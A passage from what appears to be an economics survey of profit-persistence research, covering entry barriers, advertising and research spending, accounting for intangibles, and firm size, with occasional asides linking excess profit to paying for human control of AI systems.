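Crown Cork and Seal, a fairly small can maker, persistently outperformed National Can, American Can and Continental Can, and General Motors did better than Ford, Chrysler and American Motors for a long time. Whatever kept newcomers out of each industry protected all of these companies, so it can't explain why one earned more than the rest.

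Barriers to entry and barriers to imitation protect a firm that keeps humans in control from different threats. Barriers to entry keep out newcomers that would run on unchecked AI systems from their first day. But a licence limit can't prevent the four licensed rivals from dropping their own checks. If they do, an advantage they can't copy helps the leader, because it can use part of the extra profit to pay for the human control they have given up.

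### How much industries differ

Most persistence studies don't distinguish between an industry losing its shared profits and one firm losing its lead over the others. Waring (1996), in *Industry Differences in the Persistence of Firm-Specific Returns*, separated the two by measuring manufacturing firms' return on total assets relative to their own industry. He then estimated, for each industry, how much of a firm's gap carried over from one year to the next.

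Firms' profit leads and lags hardly shrank in some industries and disappeared within a year in others. Waring concluded that earlier studies, which had estimated a single rate for all firms, had reported an average of widely varying rates.

An average λ across industries understates how much of a temporary profit gap lasts. Suppose half of all industries have a λ of 0.9 and the other half a λ of 0.1. The average is 0.5, which suggests that about 3% of a gap is left after five years. But 59% is left in the slow industries and practically nothing in the fast ones, so the average firm still has about 30% of its gap. Many firms can therefore have lasting advantages even when the average λ is moderate.

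The extremes of Waring's range probably overstate the true differences between industries, though. Estimates from industries with few firms are imprecise, and among many imprecise estimates a few will be close to zero or one by chance.

Waring then examined which features of an industry were associated with slow convergence. According to Dickinson and Sommers, he measured scale economies by the ratio of labour to capital, unrecoverable spending by research and advertising, and excess capacity by capital intensity. Leads lasted longer in industries that spent more on research, while advertising made no significant difference.

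He measured profit against the industry average, so this is mostly evidence about imitation. A barrier that raises every firm's profit by the same amount raises the average too, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Entry can still play a part, because a newcomer may copy the leader. But if existing rivals could easily copy research-based advantages, keeping newcomers out would not have preserved those advantages.

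### Rules on starting a business

Legal barriers appeal to researchers because data on them already exist. The World Bank's Doing Business project recorded the number of procedures and days needed to start a limited liability company in each country, and the cost as a percentage of income per head. A study of 13,135 listed firms in 33 countries between 2005 and 2013 combined these figures with the firms' returns on assets, measured against the average of all firms in the same year.

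The regression is a direct estimate that allows regulation to affect both the level of profit (α) and the speed of convergence (λ). It includes a separate intercept for each firm, unlike the direct estimates for the 156 US manufacturers.

| Change in entry rules | Effect on profit level (α) | Change in λ with firm intercepts | Change in λ without firm intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 more procedures | positive | +0.12 | +0.03 |
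| 10 more days | not significant | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Cost higher by 10% of income per head | positive | +0.04 | +0.02 |

The study concludes that procedures and financial costs can help established firms keep their profits, but that the time needed to comply does not. This is right for α but not for λ, which was also significantly higher where registration took more days. High profits faded more slowly there, but low profits also recovered more slowly, which makes it hard to accept the study's interpretation that profitable firms cope better with regulation.

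The size of the effects is uncertain. The data cover only nine years, and regressions with an intercept for every firm tend to underestimate λ in short series. The study omitted the usual remedy, a different estimator, on the grounds that its result should lie between those of the two simpler methods and that these were close together. For procedures, however, one estimate of the effect on λ is four times the other.

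The study's data also raise a more basic doubt about whether entry rules protect profits by keeping newcomers out. If they did, more newcomers should mean lower profits or faster convergence. But where more new limited liability companies were formed per 1,000 people of working age, established firms earned more, and the speed of convergence was no different. A plausible explanation, especially when the regression predicts profits only a year ahead, is that a growing market both attracts newcomers and raises established firms' profits. The fee for registering a company is also unlikely to have kept a serious competitor from challenging a large listed manufacturer.

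Rules that restrict larger competitors may do more to sustain profits than rules that restrict start-ups. In a 2018 study of OECD countries, Eklund and Lappi found that barriers to trade and investment were associated with more persistent profits, while barriers to entrepreneurship had no significant effect. This result makes sense, since a foreign company with money and experience is a more obvious threat to a listed firm than a local start-up is.

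### Evidence against the usual barrier measures

Maury (2018), in *Sustainable competitive advantage and profitability persistence*, tested whether barriers help firms keep their profits longer, using a large sample of firms from 23 developed countries between 1985 and 2013. Traditional measures of entry barriers did not predict a slower return of profits to the mean. An index of what he calls economic rents, which includes firm size and market share, did predict a significantly slower return, as did a record of high profits and a long-held market share. Maury distinguishes the sources of an advantage from its outcomes, and found that both helped to predict persistence but that outcomes predicted it better.

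Dickinson and Sommers reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed design in a working paper. The journal version appeared in 2012 as *Which Competitive Efforts Lead to Future Abnormal Economic Rents?*. They used 65,220 yearly observations of US listed firms from 1972 to 2003. They measured profit as the return on net operating assets, which excludes financial holdings such as spare cash. From this they subtracted an estimate of the firm's cost of capital, because riskier businesses need higher returns, and then the industry median. They also measured each possible advantage relative to the firm's industry, sorted firms by each one, and followed the groups for five years.

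| Advantage, relative to the industry | Gap in return after five years between the highest and lowest groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Spare financial assets | +3.1 |
| Credit from suppliers and other operating liabilities | +2.7 |
| Low debt | +2.3 |
| Market share | +1.0 |
| Fast payment by customers | +0.9 |
| Fast turnover of inventory | +0.8 |
| Low production cost per dollar of sales | +0.4 |
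| Advertising | +0.4 |
| Research and patents | −1.3 |
| Depreciation per dollar of sales (capital requirements) | −1.4 |

The traditional barriers rank lowest. Firms with low production costs, the proxy for scale economies, began with a lead of 3.6 points and lost nearly all of it. Firms that invested more capital than their industry earned less both at the start and five years later. The typical firm's risk-adjusted return was 3.3%, so a difference of 3 points, such as the one for spare financial assets, is large.

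Dickinson and Sommers interpret the top three rows as bargaining power over suppliers and a credible threat of retaliation. The results in the first two rows may instead partly reflect how the measures are calculated. Both measures divide by net operating assets, as does the profit measure, so a firm with few operating assets tends to score high on all three regardless of its bargaining power or ability to retaliate. Profitable firms also accumulate spare cash. When Dickinson and Sommers held current profit constant in a regression, spare financial assets still predicted profit one year ahead but not five years ahead. Supplier credit did predict profit five years ahead, so their interpretation of that measure has better support.

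### Three ways to defend barriers

Defenders of barriers can rightly answer that several of these ratios measure them badly. Production cost per dollar of sales falls when a firm gets bigger or raises its prices, so it is closer to a profit margin than to a measure of scale. Depreciation per dollar of sales shows how much equipment a firm uses up, not how much a newcomer would need. It also rises when a firm invests badly, and having more assets for the same sales lowers return on assets almost by arithmetic. Dickinson and Sommers entered zero where a company reported no figure for advertising or research. This affected 67% of the observations for advertising and 43% for research, although some of those firms may really have spent nothing.

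Large firms also work in several industries, which makes it hard to tell which industry's entry barriers protect their profits. *The Impact of Diversification on Industry Effects in Firm Profitability Forecasting* builds on a finding by Schröder and Yim (2018) that profit forecasts based on industry patterns are more accurate than those based on economy-wide patterns only for companies with a single line of business. The effect of an industry's entry barriers should therefore also be harder to detect in diversified companies.

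But measurement error usually pulls an estimated effect towards zero, so it doesn't easily explain why capital spending predicted lower profits at both one and five years, with other advantages held constant. Poor proxies are a good reason to doubt that barriers are useless, but they aren't evidence that barriers protect profits.

Another defence is that Dickinson and Sommers subtracted the industry median from each firm's profit, so their results can't show the effect of a barrier that protects every member of an industry equally. In the ferry industry, the licences lift all five companies to at least 10%, but four of them would show no abnormal profit after the median is subtracted. Firms may also free-ride on each other's barriers, since one company's spending to keep newcomers out protects its rivals for free.

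Some evidence supports this. Median risk-adjusted returns ranged from 10.1% in tobacco to 0.9% in coal, and Dickinson and Sommers' method removes such differences between industries. Adjusting for industry and risk reduced their five-year gap for advertising from more than 5 points to 0.4. They also cite Cheng (2005), which split abnormal returns on equity into industry and firm parts and found that returns rose with barriers at both levels, though it looked only one year ahead. Bou and Satorra found permanent profit differences between Spanish industries as well as between firms.

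Other results suggest that whole-industry protection explains only a small part of lasting differences in profit. Bou and Satorra found more variation between firms than between industries. In Dickinson and Sommers' data, the gap between the most and least profitable firms was 8.4 points after five years. Adjusting for risk reduced it to 4.2, and then subtracting the industry median reduced it only to 4.0. If barriers shared across an industry caused most of the lasting differences, subtracting the median should have reduced the gap much more. However, their 48 industries are broad and may contain narrower closed markets that this adjustment misses.

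High capital requirements don't reliably protect profits, even when whole industries are compared. The five industries with the highest depreciation per dollar of sales were petroleum, communications, precious metals, coal and utilities. All five had median risk-adjusted returns of 2.0% or less, against 3.3% for all firms. Governments limit prices in some of these industries and world markets set them in others, so the low returns don't rule out some protection from capital requirements, but they do show that an industry can be very expensive to enter without being especially profitable.

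A 1973 finding by the economist Harold Demsetz supports the same conclusion. Large firms in concentrated industries earned more than large firms elsewhere, but small firms in those industries did not earn more than small firms elsewhere. If high barriers protected every firm in a concentrated industry, the small firms should have earned more too.

The last defence is that Maury's results are correct but could be explained by barriers. An effective barrier produces high profits, growth and a large market share, so size and share could predict persistence because they result from barriers that nobody has measured. On this view, outcomes predict persistence better than sources of advantage do because a market share that has lasted for ten years reflects patents, loyal customers, good managers and luck together, while a research budget reflects one attempt to gain an advantage, which may have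 failed.

This is probably the best explanation of the pattern. Investors can still use size and market share to predict which firms will stay profitable, regardless of how the firms gained them, but a manager can't assume that gaining share would bring the same protection.

Past profit, Maury's other strong predictor, needs even more caution. A firm with a low λ and a high p* also has a long record of high profits, and it looks like a slow converger when measured only against the norm. The record also doesn't show whether the firm's profits are high because its industry is closed, which protects it only from newcomers, or because it has something its existing rivals have been unable to copy.

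## Advertising and research spending

A firm can try to buy an advantage that its rivals can't copy, usually by spending on advertising or research. Advertising intensity is advertising spending divided by sales, and research intensity is research and development spending divided by sales. A company that sells $2 billion of goods a year and spends $60 million on advertising and $100 million on research has an advertising intensity of 3% and a research intensity of 5%. Some studies calculate these ratios for each firm and others for whole industries, and the choice matters a great deal.

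Research intensity measures effort but not success. Two drug makers may each spend 15% of sales on research, and one may find a bestseller while the other finds nothing. Patents are closer to a result, but many firms develop products without applying for a patent, which is why Wiberg (2009), in *Persistence of Profits and the Systematic Search for Knowledge*, used reported spending instead. Firms in some industries also patent their inventions more readily than firms in others, so patents per dollar of sales partly reflect that difference. None of the studies below directly measures successful innovation, meaning innovation that customers will pay extra for or that lowers costs, though a large market share in a research-intensive industry may be a sign of it.

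### Lasting advantage or costly rivalry

On one view, advertising and research spending give a firm a lasting advantage. Customers keep buying brands they have known since childhood, and a new rival can't quickly match decades of advertising. Research works in a similar way if each discovery makes the next one easier. Newcomers haven't done the earlier research, so they face what Wiberg calls a knowledge barrier.

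Mueller explained low profits in concentrated industries with the opposite view, that the spending uses up the profit it wins. Suppose two firms share a market and each earns $20 million. Advertising costs $5 million, and a firm that advertises alone takes $8 million of profit from the other. If both advertise, the campaigns cancel out and each firm earns $15 million.

| Profit of the first firm ($ million) | Rival doesn't advertise | Rival advertises |
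|---|---|---|
| First firm doesn't advertise | 20 | 12 |
| First firm advertises | 23 | 15 |

The first firm earns $3 million more by advertising, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both advertise and each earns $15 million instead of the $20 million it would earn if neither did. Neither can free the money for something else, such as human control of its AI systems, because a firm that stopped advertising alone would save $5 million but lose $8 million. Mueller cites work by Julian Simon and John Cable that found a few competing firms will advertise more than a monopolist would.

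Both views can be true of the same industry. Heavy advertising may keep newcomers out while established firms spend much of the resulting profit competing with each other.

Even a clear positive relation between advertising and profit wouldn't mean that a firm could raise its profit by advertising more. Mueller gives the example of beer and toothpaste. Advertising can distinguish brands in both markets, but perhaps more easily in one. If firms in each market already spend the most profitable amount on advertising, those in the market with more scope for branding will advertise more and earn more. A firm in the other market that matched their spending would reduce its own profit.

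### Advertising pays market leaders most

In a 1983 report, Mueller tested whether advertising and patents predict long-run profit (p*) in 552 large US companies between 1950 and 1972. He used industry figures, not the firms' own. For each company, he averaged the advertising intensity of its industries, weighted by its sales in each, and did the same with patents per dollar of sales.

He also included market share multiplied by advertising intensity as a separate variable. It had a positive effect, as expected if a large share is worth more in industries that advertise heavily. The table shows how much higher long-run profit was, as a percentage of the norm, for a firm with ten more points of market share. In the cautious estimate, profits follow a single path towards their long-run level, while in the flexible one the path can change direction once or twice. The middle row follows from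 the same coefficients.

| Advertising intensity of the industry | Cautious estimate | Flexible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +6% | +14% |
| 1% | +21% | +36% |
| 5% | +77% | +125% |

The pattern is more believable than the estimated size of the effect. By the cautious estimate, a firm with 20% of a market where advertising takes 5% of sales would permanently earn more than a firm with almost no share, by about one and a half times the norm. The equation's simple product term makes the effect rise in a straight line, so the estimate is least reliable at such extremes. But the product of market share and advertising was statistically significant in both versions, and it makes sense that a brand would be worth most to the firm that won the market.

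In the 1983 report, industry advertising also had a positive effect on its own. Even for a firm with a negligible market share, five more points of advertising intensity went with long-run profit that was higher by about 20% of the norm on the cautious estimate and about 32% on the flexible one. Patents had no significant effect alone, and combining them with market share didn't help.

Three years later, Mueller published *Profits in the Long Run*, a book on the same companies. He concluded that those with persistently high profits had large market shares and sold differentiated products, which customers don't regard as interchangeable with those of rivals. According to the chapter *Profitability and the firm's own advertising, patent activity, risk, and other characteristics* (Mueller, 1986), both industry advertising and industry patenting now predicted a firm's profit, but only in combination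 with its market share. He interpreted them as signs of how much profit an industry's leaders could make, not as sources of profit in themselves.

Both works find that market share is worth more where firms advertise heavily, so this finding is more reliable than the one for patents, which appears only in the book. Both works cover the same companies, so the patent finding must depend on how he measured patents or set up the equation. The patent figures in the 1983 report were crude because the official statistics had no data for several industries, which he entered as zero, and only broad averages for others. Such errors would tend to hide a real effect. He also suggested that the value of a patent may vary so much between industries that patent counts are poor predictors of profit.

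Pharmaceuticals are a good test because drug makers spend heavily on both advertising and research, and patents protect their discoveries. Before Mueller accounted for market share, a company that made only drugs had a projected long-run profit about 60% above the norm on the cautious estimate and about 110% above it on the flexible one. Adding the industry's advertising intensity, patent intensity and concentration changed these figures little. Adding the firm's own market share removed the effect from the cautious estimate and cut it to about 27% in the flexible one, where it was barely significant.

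The extra profit went to drug companies with large market shares, and being in the industry brought little by itself. Mueller's product categories were narrow, so a company with one successful patented drug could have a large share of its category. In that case, the innovation causes both the share and the profit. Even after Mueller allowed for market share, the projected long-run profit in the category that includes razors was more than double the norm on the flexible estimate.

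Breakfast cereals and soap come closer to showing the effect of advertising alone. Companies in flour and cereals had long-run profits 44% above the norm, but the gap fell to 28% when Mueller controlled for advertising intensity, patents and concentration. In soaps and detergents, a gap of about 25% disappeared with the same controls. Much of these industries' advantage is therefore associated with features they share with other industries, and Mueller attributes the change mainly to advertising.

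### The opposite result for 1980–99

Gschwandtner also used industry figures for advertising and research, but found nearly the reverse for the 92 firms in her last period. The table gives her coefficients, first with only industry characteristics in the regression and then with firm characteristics added.

| | Advertising | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on p*, industry characteristics only | −7.7 | not significant |
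| Effect on p*, firm characteristics added | −4.6 | not significant |
| Effect on λ, industry characteristics only | +1.1, not significant | not significant |
| Effect on λ, firm characteristics added | −1.2 | −0.01 |

In industries that advertised heavily, firms' profits converged faster and to a lower level. Research spending lowered λ very slightly and had no significant effect on p*. Gschwandtner's explanation is that in these years the rivalry cost firms more than the protection from competitors was worth.

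The paper gives no units for the two variables, so it is hard to say how large the effects are. If the variables are fractions of sales, a one-percentage-point increase in advertising intensity lowers p* by 0.046, or 4.6% of the norm. In Mueller's cautious estimate, the same increase raises p* by about 4.1% of the norm for a firm with a negligible market share. The two estimates would then be nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, even though both studies cover the same country and use the same kind of industry measure.

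The negative effect of advertising on p* is her firmer result because it appears in both regressions. The effect on λ changes sign when she adds the firm characteristics, as often happens with many related variables and few firms. The same regression produced the impossibly large effect of concentration on λ, so its estimate for advertising is best treated as very uncertain.

### A firm's own research budget

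Wiberg measured each firm's own spending on research, which neither of the previous two studies does. His sample was 293 large listed companies from 14 European countries between 1984 and 2004. He predicted each company's return on assets, relative to the sample average, from its return the year before and its earlier research intensity. Each firm had its own intercept, so the estimates compare years when a firm spent more on research with years when the same firm spent less.

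An increase of one percentage point in research intensity was associated with a return on assets 0.25 points higher the next year. Because λ was 0.35 in this regression, a permanent one-point increase would eventually add about 0.38 points. A company that went from no research to spending 4% of sales on it, roughly the average among those that reported any, would eventually gain about 1.5 points. That is useful, but much smaller than the 13 points by which the most profitable seventh of the companies exceeded the average in 1984.

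The effect was smaller when he used older research spending.

| Research intensity measured | Change in return on assets per extra point |
|---|---|
| One year earlier | +0.25 |
| Two years earlier | +0.18 |
| Three years earlier | +0.14 |

Wiberg takes the decline as a sign that profits also pay for research. He cites an estimate that research takes about two years on average to bring in revenue, so if research spending only caused profit, its effect should not be strongest after one year. He thinks profitable firms do more research, which then keeps them profitable. A five-year average of research spending also predicted profit, which fits his view that steady effort matters more than any single year's budget.

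A bigger problem is that few companies reported research spending. Only 4 of the 293 did in 1984, and 81 did in 2004. The regressions use almost every firm in almost every year, so they apparently treat companies that reported nothing as having spent nothing. A company that had funded research for decades would then look as if it had started only when it first reported the spending. If companies tended to start reporting when business was good, the estimated effect of research would be too high. The sample also contains only survivors, so it leaves out any company that spent heavily on research and failed.

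### Does the spending slow convergence?

Wiberg expected profits to converge more slowly in companies that do a lot of research. His regressions can't test this, because in them research can affect only the level of profit, not the speed of convergence. A test would need an interaction term between research intensity and last year's profit. He found that λ differs between industries, but he didn't relate the differences to research.

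Of the 16 earlier studies of profit persistence that Wiberg lists, only four considered research or patents, and all four reported an effect. One of them, by Waring, found that leads last longer in industries that spend more on research. According to Wiberg, this effect works through market share, which would fit Mueller's conclusion that these industry characteristics matter mainly for firms with a large market share.

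*Marketing intensity and persistence of firm performance*, by Jaisinghani, Kaur and colleagues, did include an interaction term, though for marketing. The study followed 165 listed companies in Indonesia from 2007 to 2016. Its marketing measure covers all marketing and selling costs, not just advertising, and averaged 17% of sales. Its profit measure is profit before interest, tax and depreciation as a percentage of sales.

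In the paper's main results, a company with marketing intensity ten points higher in one year had a profit margin 2.3 or 4.3 points higher the next year, depending on the estimator. The paper concludes that marketing raises performance. It also suggests that Indonesian firms keep their profits partly because marketing makes customers reluctant to switch.

The interaction term points the other way. It implies that λ is 0.61 minus 2.28 times marketing intensity.

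| Marketing intensity | Implied λ |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 |
| 12.6% (median) | 0.32 |
| 17.2% (mean) | 0.22 |
| 30% | −0.07 |

By this estimate, profits converge faster in companies that spend more on marketing. Jaisinghani and colleagues report the negative sign in a check on their main results but don't discuss what it means for persistence.

There are good reasons not to rely on this estimate. The regression with the interaction leaves out marketing intensity itself, so the interaction term also picks up any direct effect of marketing on profit. The regression also fails one of the tests the paper uses to check its estimates. And the relation can't be linear over the sample's whole range of marketing intensity, because some companies spent more than 90% of their sales on marketing. For them the implied λ is below −1, which would mean that their profits swing ever more widely and never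 settle.

Even the effect on the level of profit depends on the method. When the study compared marketing with profit in the same year, marketing spending ten points higher went with a profit margin 3 points lower. This is partly arithmetic, since every rupiah spent on marketing reduces that year's profit unless it brings in sales at once. The effect also turned negative in a simpler regression that gave each company its own intercept but did not control for past profit.

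Arithmetic can also produce the positive effect a year later. If two companies had the same margin last year but one ran an unusually expensive campaign, that company must have been earning more before marketing costs. If its marketing budget returns to normal this year, its margin rises, even if the campaign won no customers.

### Profits that come from the accounts

The way accountants usually treat advertising and research affects every study in this section. They record a factory as an asset and charge its cost gradually as it wears out, but they usually charge spending on research or advertising all at once and record no asset. Gort and Singamsetti (1976), in *Concentration and Profit Rates*, note that this practice generally makes profit rates look too high.

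Suppose a company owns $800 million of buildings and equipment and spends $100 million on research every year. Each year's research loses a fifth of its original value annually, so at the end of any year the last five years' research is worth $80 million, $60 million, $40 million, $20 million and zero, or $200 million in total. The company earns $80 million a year after paying for research, and the normal return is 8%.

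| | Research charged at once | Research treated as an asset |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly charge for research | $100 million | $100 million |
| Profit | $80 million | $80 million |
| Assets | $800 million | $1,000 million |
| Profit rate | 10% | 8% |
| Abnormal profit | +25% of the norm | 0 |

Only the assets differ between the two methods. The yearly charge is $100 million either way, because the company spends that much on research each year and the research from each of five years loses $20 million of value. In its published accounts, the company earns 25% more than the norm every year, and the standard equation would give it a p* of 0.25. But it earns a normal return on everything it has invested, so it has no excess profit to pay for human control.

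The result changes if spending is growing. Let K be the assets in the accounts, S the value of the brands and knowledge left out of them, r the true return on both together and g the yearly growth of S. True profit is r(K + S). Reported profit is lower by gS, because the accounts charge not only what replaces worn-out knowledge but also what adds to it. Dividing by K gives

reported profit rate = r + (r − g) × S/K

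In the example, r is 8% and S/K is 0.25, so a company that doesn't grow reports 10%. It would report the correct 8% if its stock of knowledge grew by 8% a year, and 7% if the stock grew by 12%. Charging the spending at once therefore overstates the profitability of a mature company that spends steadily and understates that of a company expanding its research quickly.

How much this distorts Mueller's results depends on how long advertising lasts. He found published estimates of its yearly loss of value ranging from 5% to 100%. At 100%, there is no missing asset and no distortion. If advertising lasts five years, like the research in the example, and a firm's yearly sales are 1.5 times its assets, steady advertising at 5% of sales makes the reported profit rate about 15% higher than the true rate. That could account for most of the 20% that Mueller's cautious estimate attributes to industry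 advertising for a firm with a negligible share.

Accounting explains much less of his main finding. In an industry with the same 5% advertising intensity, ten more points of market share went with long-run profit that was higher by 77% of the norm. The size of the missing asset depends on how much a firm advertises, so accounting alone could produce this result only if market leaders advertised far more, relative to their sales, than the rest of their industry.

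The distortion is also unlikely to explain the positive effect of research that Wiberg found, because each company's own intercept absorbs a constant overstatement of profit, and a company that increases its research reports lower profits at first. It also can't easily explain the negative effect of advertising on p* that Gschwandtner found, since steady spending pushes the estimate upwards. If most of the advertisers in her sample were not increasing their spending quickly, the true effect would be more negative than her estimate.

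### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears when the results are sorted by what each study measured.

| | Long-run profit | Short-run persistence (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising in the industry | positive (Mueller), negative (Gschwandtner) | no effect (Waring), negative (Gschwandtner) |
| Research in the industry | no effect (Gschwandtner) | positive (Waring), slightly negative (Gschwandtner) |
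| The firm's own research | positive (Wiberg) | not tested |
| The firm's own marketing | depends on the method (Jaisinghani and colleagues) | negative, but weak evidence (Jaisinghani and colleagues) |

Wiberg found that a firm earns more after increasing its own research, while Gschwandtner found that firms in research-heavy industries earn no more than others. These results can both be true. In the two-firm example above, advertising raises a firm's profit by $3 million whatever its rival does, yet both firms would earn $5 million more if neither advertised. A study of single firms would therefore find that advertising raises profit, while a study of industries would find that it lowers profit.

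Waring and Gschwandtner contradict each other on the relationship between research spending and λ. Waring's result deserves more weight because he studied almost 13,000 firms and Gschwandtner studied 92. But his result is still subject to the accounting problem. If some firms in an industry steadily spend more on research than others, their reported profits can show a permanent lead that isn't real, which can be mistaken for slow convergence.

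The conflict over industry advertising and long-run profit is harder to resolve. Mueller's data end in 1972 and Gschwandtner's begin in 1980, so advertising may have stopped protecting profits in between. But Dickinson and Sommers, using data from 1972 to 2003, found that heavy advertisers earned over 5 points more than light ones after five years, before adjusting for risk and industry. Part of that gap may reflect risk or accounting, but it makes a complete reversal after 1980 unlikely.

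A more likely reason is the mix of firms in each sample. If advertising mainly raises the profits of market leaders, its average effect will be positive in a sample with many leaders and may be negative in one with few. Mueller's market share data were accurate enough to identify the leaders, but Gschwandtner's measure was too faulty for that.

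## Firm size, diversification and mergers

A firm's size is different from its market share, although market leaders are often large. A steelmaker with $20 billion of sales has 2% of a $1 trillion world market, while a workshop with $20 million of sales may build half of its country's church organs. Size also differs from diversification, the spread of a firm's sales over several industries. The steelmaker may sell only steel, and a family firm with fifty employees may run a bakery, a bus company and a hotel.

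Larger food manufacturers don't always have larger market shares. Gschwandtner and Hirsch (2016), in *What drives firm profitability?*, studied 125 listed companies in the United States and 5,494 companies of all kinds in five European countries. The American companies had average assets of $2.5 billion, about 130 times the European average of $19.2 million. Their average market share was 2.3%, compared with 7.5% for the European companies, because they sold in much bigger markets.

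### Why size might help, and why it might not

The oldest argument for size is lower cost per unit. *Profit Persistence in the Food Industry* (Gschwandtner and Hirsch, 2011) cites research finding that US chicken slaughtering plants twice the average size had 8% lower unit costs. This advantage comes from the size of the plant, so a large company that owns twenty small plants doesn't get it. Regulation favors large companies more directly, because winning approval for a new additive or health claim in the European Union costs so much that very few small food makers can attempt it.

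Large firms can also bargain harder. In Spain the five biggest supermarket chains had 79% of the market in 2004, and a small supplier has little choice but to accept their price. Large firms may also have financial and political advantages. Banks usually lend to them on better terms, which helps them through a bad year, and a government is more likely to listen to a company with 50,000 employees, or to rescue it. These advantages could also keep an unprofitable large firm going for years, in which case size would slow convergence from below the norm as well as from above.

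However, large organizations can be inefficient. They need more layers of management, and managers may pursue growth at the expense of profit. One study of European manufacturing and services found that larger firms were less profitable.

The persistence studies measure size by the logarithm of total assets, so their results can't distinguish between these arguments. The measure is also biased because profit rates usually have total assets in the denominator, so a company that overpays for a factory looks both larger and less profitable.

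### Size among large American companies

In Gschwandtner's study of four periods, size had its clearest effect in the first, 1950–72. Larger firms had a significantly higher λ, and no other firm or industry characteristic mattered. Taken literally, the coefficient means that a firm with twice the assets has a λ 0.23 higher, as much as the average λ in that sample. That is hard to believe from a regression that explains only about 7% of the variation, so only its sign is of much use. Size had no significant effect on p*.

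In the next two periods, size had no significant effect on λ or p*. The result for 1980–99 depends on the other variables in the regression. With the basic set of characteristics, the effect of size was negative or close to zero. With mergers, advertising, research and trade added, size significantly raised both λ and p*. An effect that changes this much in a sample of 92 firms is weak evidence, although the journal version of the study lists firm size as a key determinant.

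In Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner's direct estimate, by contrast, size raised the constant in the profit equation (α) and lowered λ, so the profits of large firms converged faster and, for most firms, to a higher level. Both effects are small. Having ten times the assets would raise a long-run profit rate of 5% to about 5.3%, but would reduce a rate of 10% to about 9.6%, because at that level the lower λ outweighs the higher α. Their two-step estimates on the same data show no significant effect of size on λ or p*, and they report that Yurtoglu found none in Turkey either.

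Maury's index doesn't settle the matter, because it combines size with market share.

### What samples of large survivors leave out

Nearly all of these results come from companies that were large at the start and still existed decades later, and this selection can hide an effect of size. If small firms are more likely to fail, and firms fail when their profits are low, the small firms that survive will be unusually profitable. Comparing them with large survivors will then understate the benefit of size.

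Gschwandtner's comparison of 85 survivors with 72 companies that left the market fits this account. Size had no significant effect among the survivors, but among the companies that left, larger ones had a higher λ and a higher p*. The most profitable third of the survivors began 47% above the norm and converged to 35% above it, while the most profitable third of the companies that left began 45% above and converged to only 9% above. Leaving doesn't always mean failing, since most of the 72 merged or were bought, and 9 had a p* significantly above the norm.

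The 2011 study by Gschwandtner and Hirsch covers 1996 to 2008, uses the two-step method, and sets almost no lower limit on firm size. This matters because 96% of EU food companies have fewer than 50 employees and assets below €10 million, though they account for only 21% of the industry's sales.

| | Firms | Mean λ | Effect of size on λ | Effect of size on p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 679 | 0.06 | positive, weakly significant | not significant |
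| France | 2,394 | 0.19 | positive | not significant |
| Italy | 548 | 0.14 | not significant | not significant |
| Spain | 867 | 0.20 | positive | positive, weakly significant |
| UK | 188 | 0.23 | positive | positive, weakly significant |

Profits converged more slowly in larger firms in four of the five countries. The evidence is strongest for France and Spain, because the British regressions as a whole are not statistically significant. All the characteristics together explain 3% or less of the variation in λ in every country, so knowing a firm's size does little to help predict how fast its profits will converge. In the UK, a larger market share was associated with lower long-run profit and larger size with higher long-run profit, which is another reason to treat size and market share separately.

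The average λ is also well below the 0.4 or more that most studies of whole manufacturing sectors report. Gschwandtner and Hirsch attribute the gap to strong price competition and powerful retailers. Part of it probably arises because the series covers only thirteen years.

Even this sample leaves out some of the most relevant firms. It includes only companies with data for all thirteen years, so those that closed are missing. The study also discarded the top and bottom 5% of profit rates in each year, which removed any company that fell in either group even once. The sample therefore lacks the most profitable companies, which have the most excess profit to spend on human control.

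Later studies of European food companies also found that size helps. In *Abnormal profits and profit persistence*, Hirsch (2014) found that size raised both the level and the persistence of abnormal profit, and that it also drove persistence among 590 dairy processors. Hirsch and Gschwandtner (2013) likewise call size an important driver of persistence in *Profit persistence in the food industry*, the journal version of the food study. However, Gschwandtner and Hirsch (2016) point out that the estimator used in that version can show how size affects abnormal profit but not how it affects λ. These studies also share much of their data, so they add less independent support than their number suggests.

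The choice of sample probably doesn't explain everything. The American companies in the 2016 paper were listed, mostly large, and had at least ten years of data, yet size still raised their profits significantly, though less than in Europe. Market share had no significant effect in either sample. Size may matter more in food than in other industries because suppliers face powerful buyers.

Evidence from retailers fits this explanation. In *Profitability and profit persistence in EU food retailing*, Hirsch, Lanter and Finger studied 12,786 food retailers in France, Spain and Sweden between 2006 and 2014. They found that profits were highly persistent, which they attribute to retailers' bargaining power over food makers. Profits were even more persistent for top competitors, such as members of the five largest chains. If bargaining power protects these firms, a small shop may get the benefit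 by belonging to a large chain.

### Does diversification slow convergence?

Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner suggested that a diversified company's profits adjust slowly because several industries have to adjust, but neither of the two US studies measured diversification.

Operating in more industries can't by itself slow a firm's profit convergence, because competitors erode its leads in different industries at the same time. If rivals need ten years to erode a lead in either paint or glass, a company that leads in both will have lost both leads after ten years.

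The profit equation shows the same thing. Suppose a company has n equal divisions, and each division's abnormal profit is λ times last year's plus a random shock. Averaging over the divisions gives

company's abnormal profit this year = λ × company's abnormal profit last year + average shock

λ is the same as for a single division, and only the shock is different. If the shocks are independent and equally variable, the standard deviation of their average is that of one shock divided by √n, so four divisions make the yearly shocks to total profit half as large. The table follows an 8-point shock to one business when λ is 0.5.

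| Years after the shock | The business on its own | Company with four equal divisions, including this one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The diversified company has steadier profits, but half of any gap still disappears each year.

Diversification can raise the estimated λ under other conditions, such as when divisions converge at different speeds. If one of two divisions has a λ of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and their shocks are independent and equally large, the standard equation gives about 0.77 for the whole company rather than their average of 0.5. Shocks build up in the slow division, so its profits swing more and account for most of the variation in the total.

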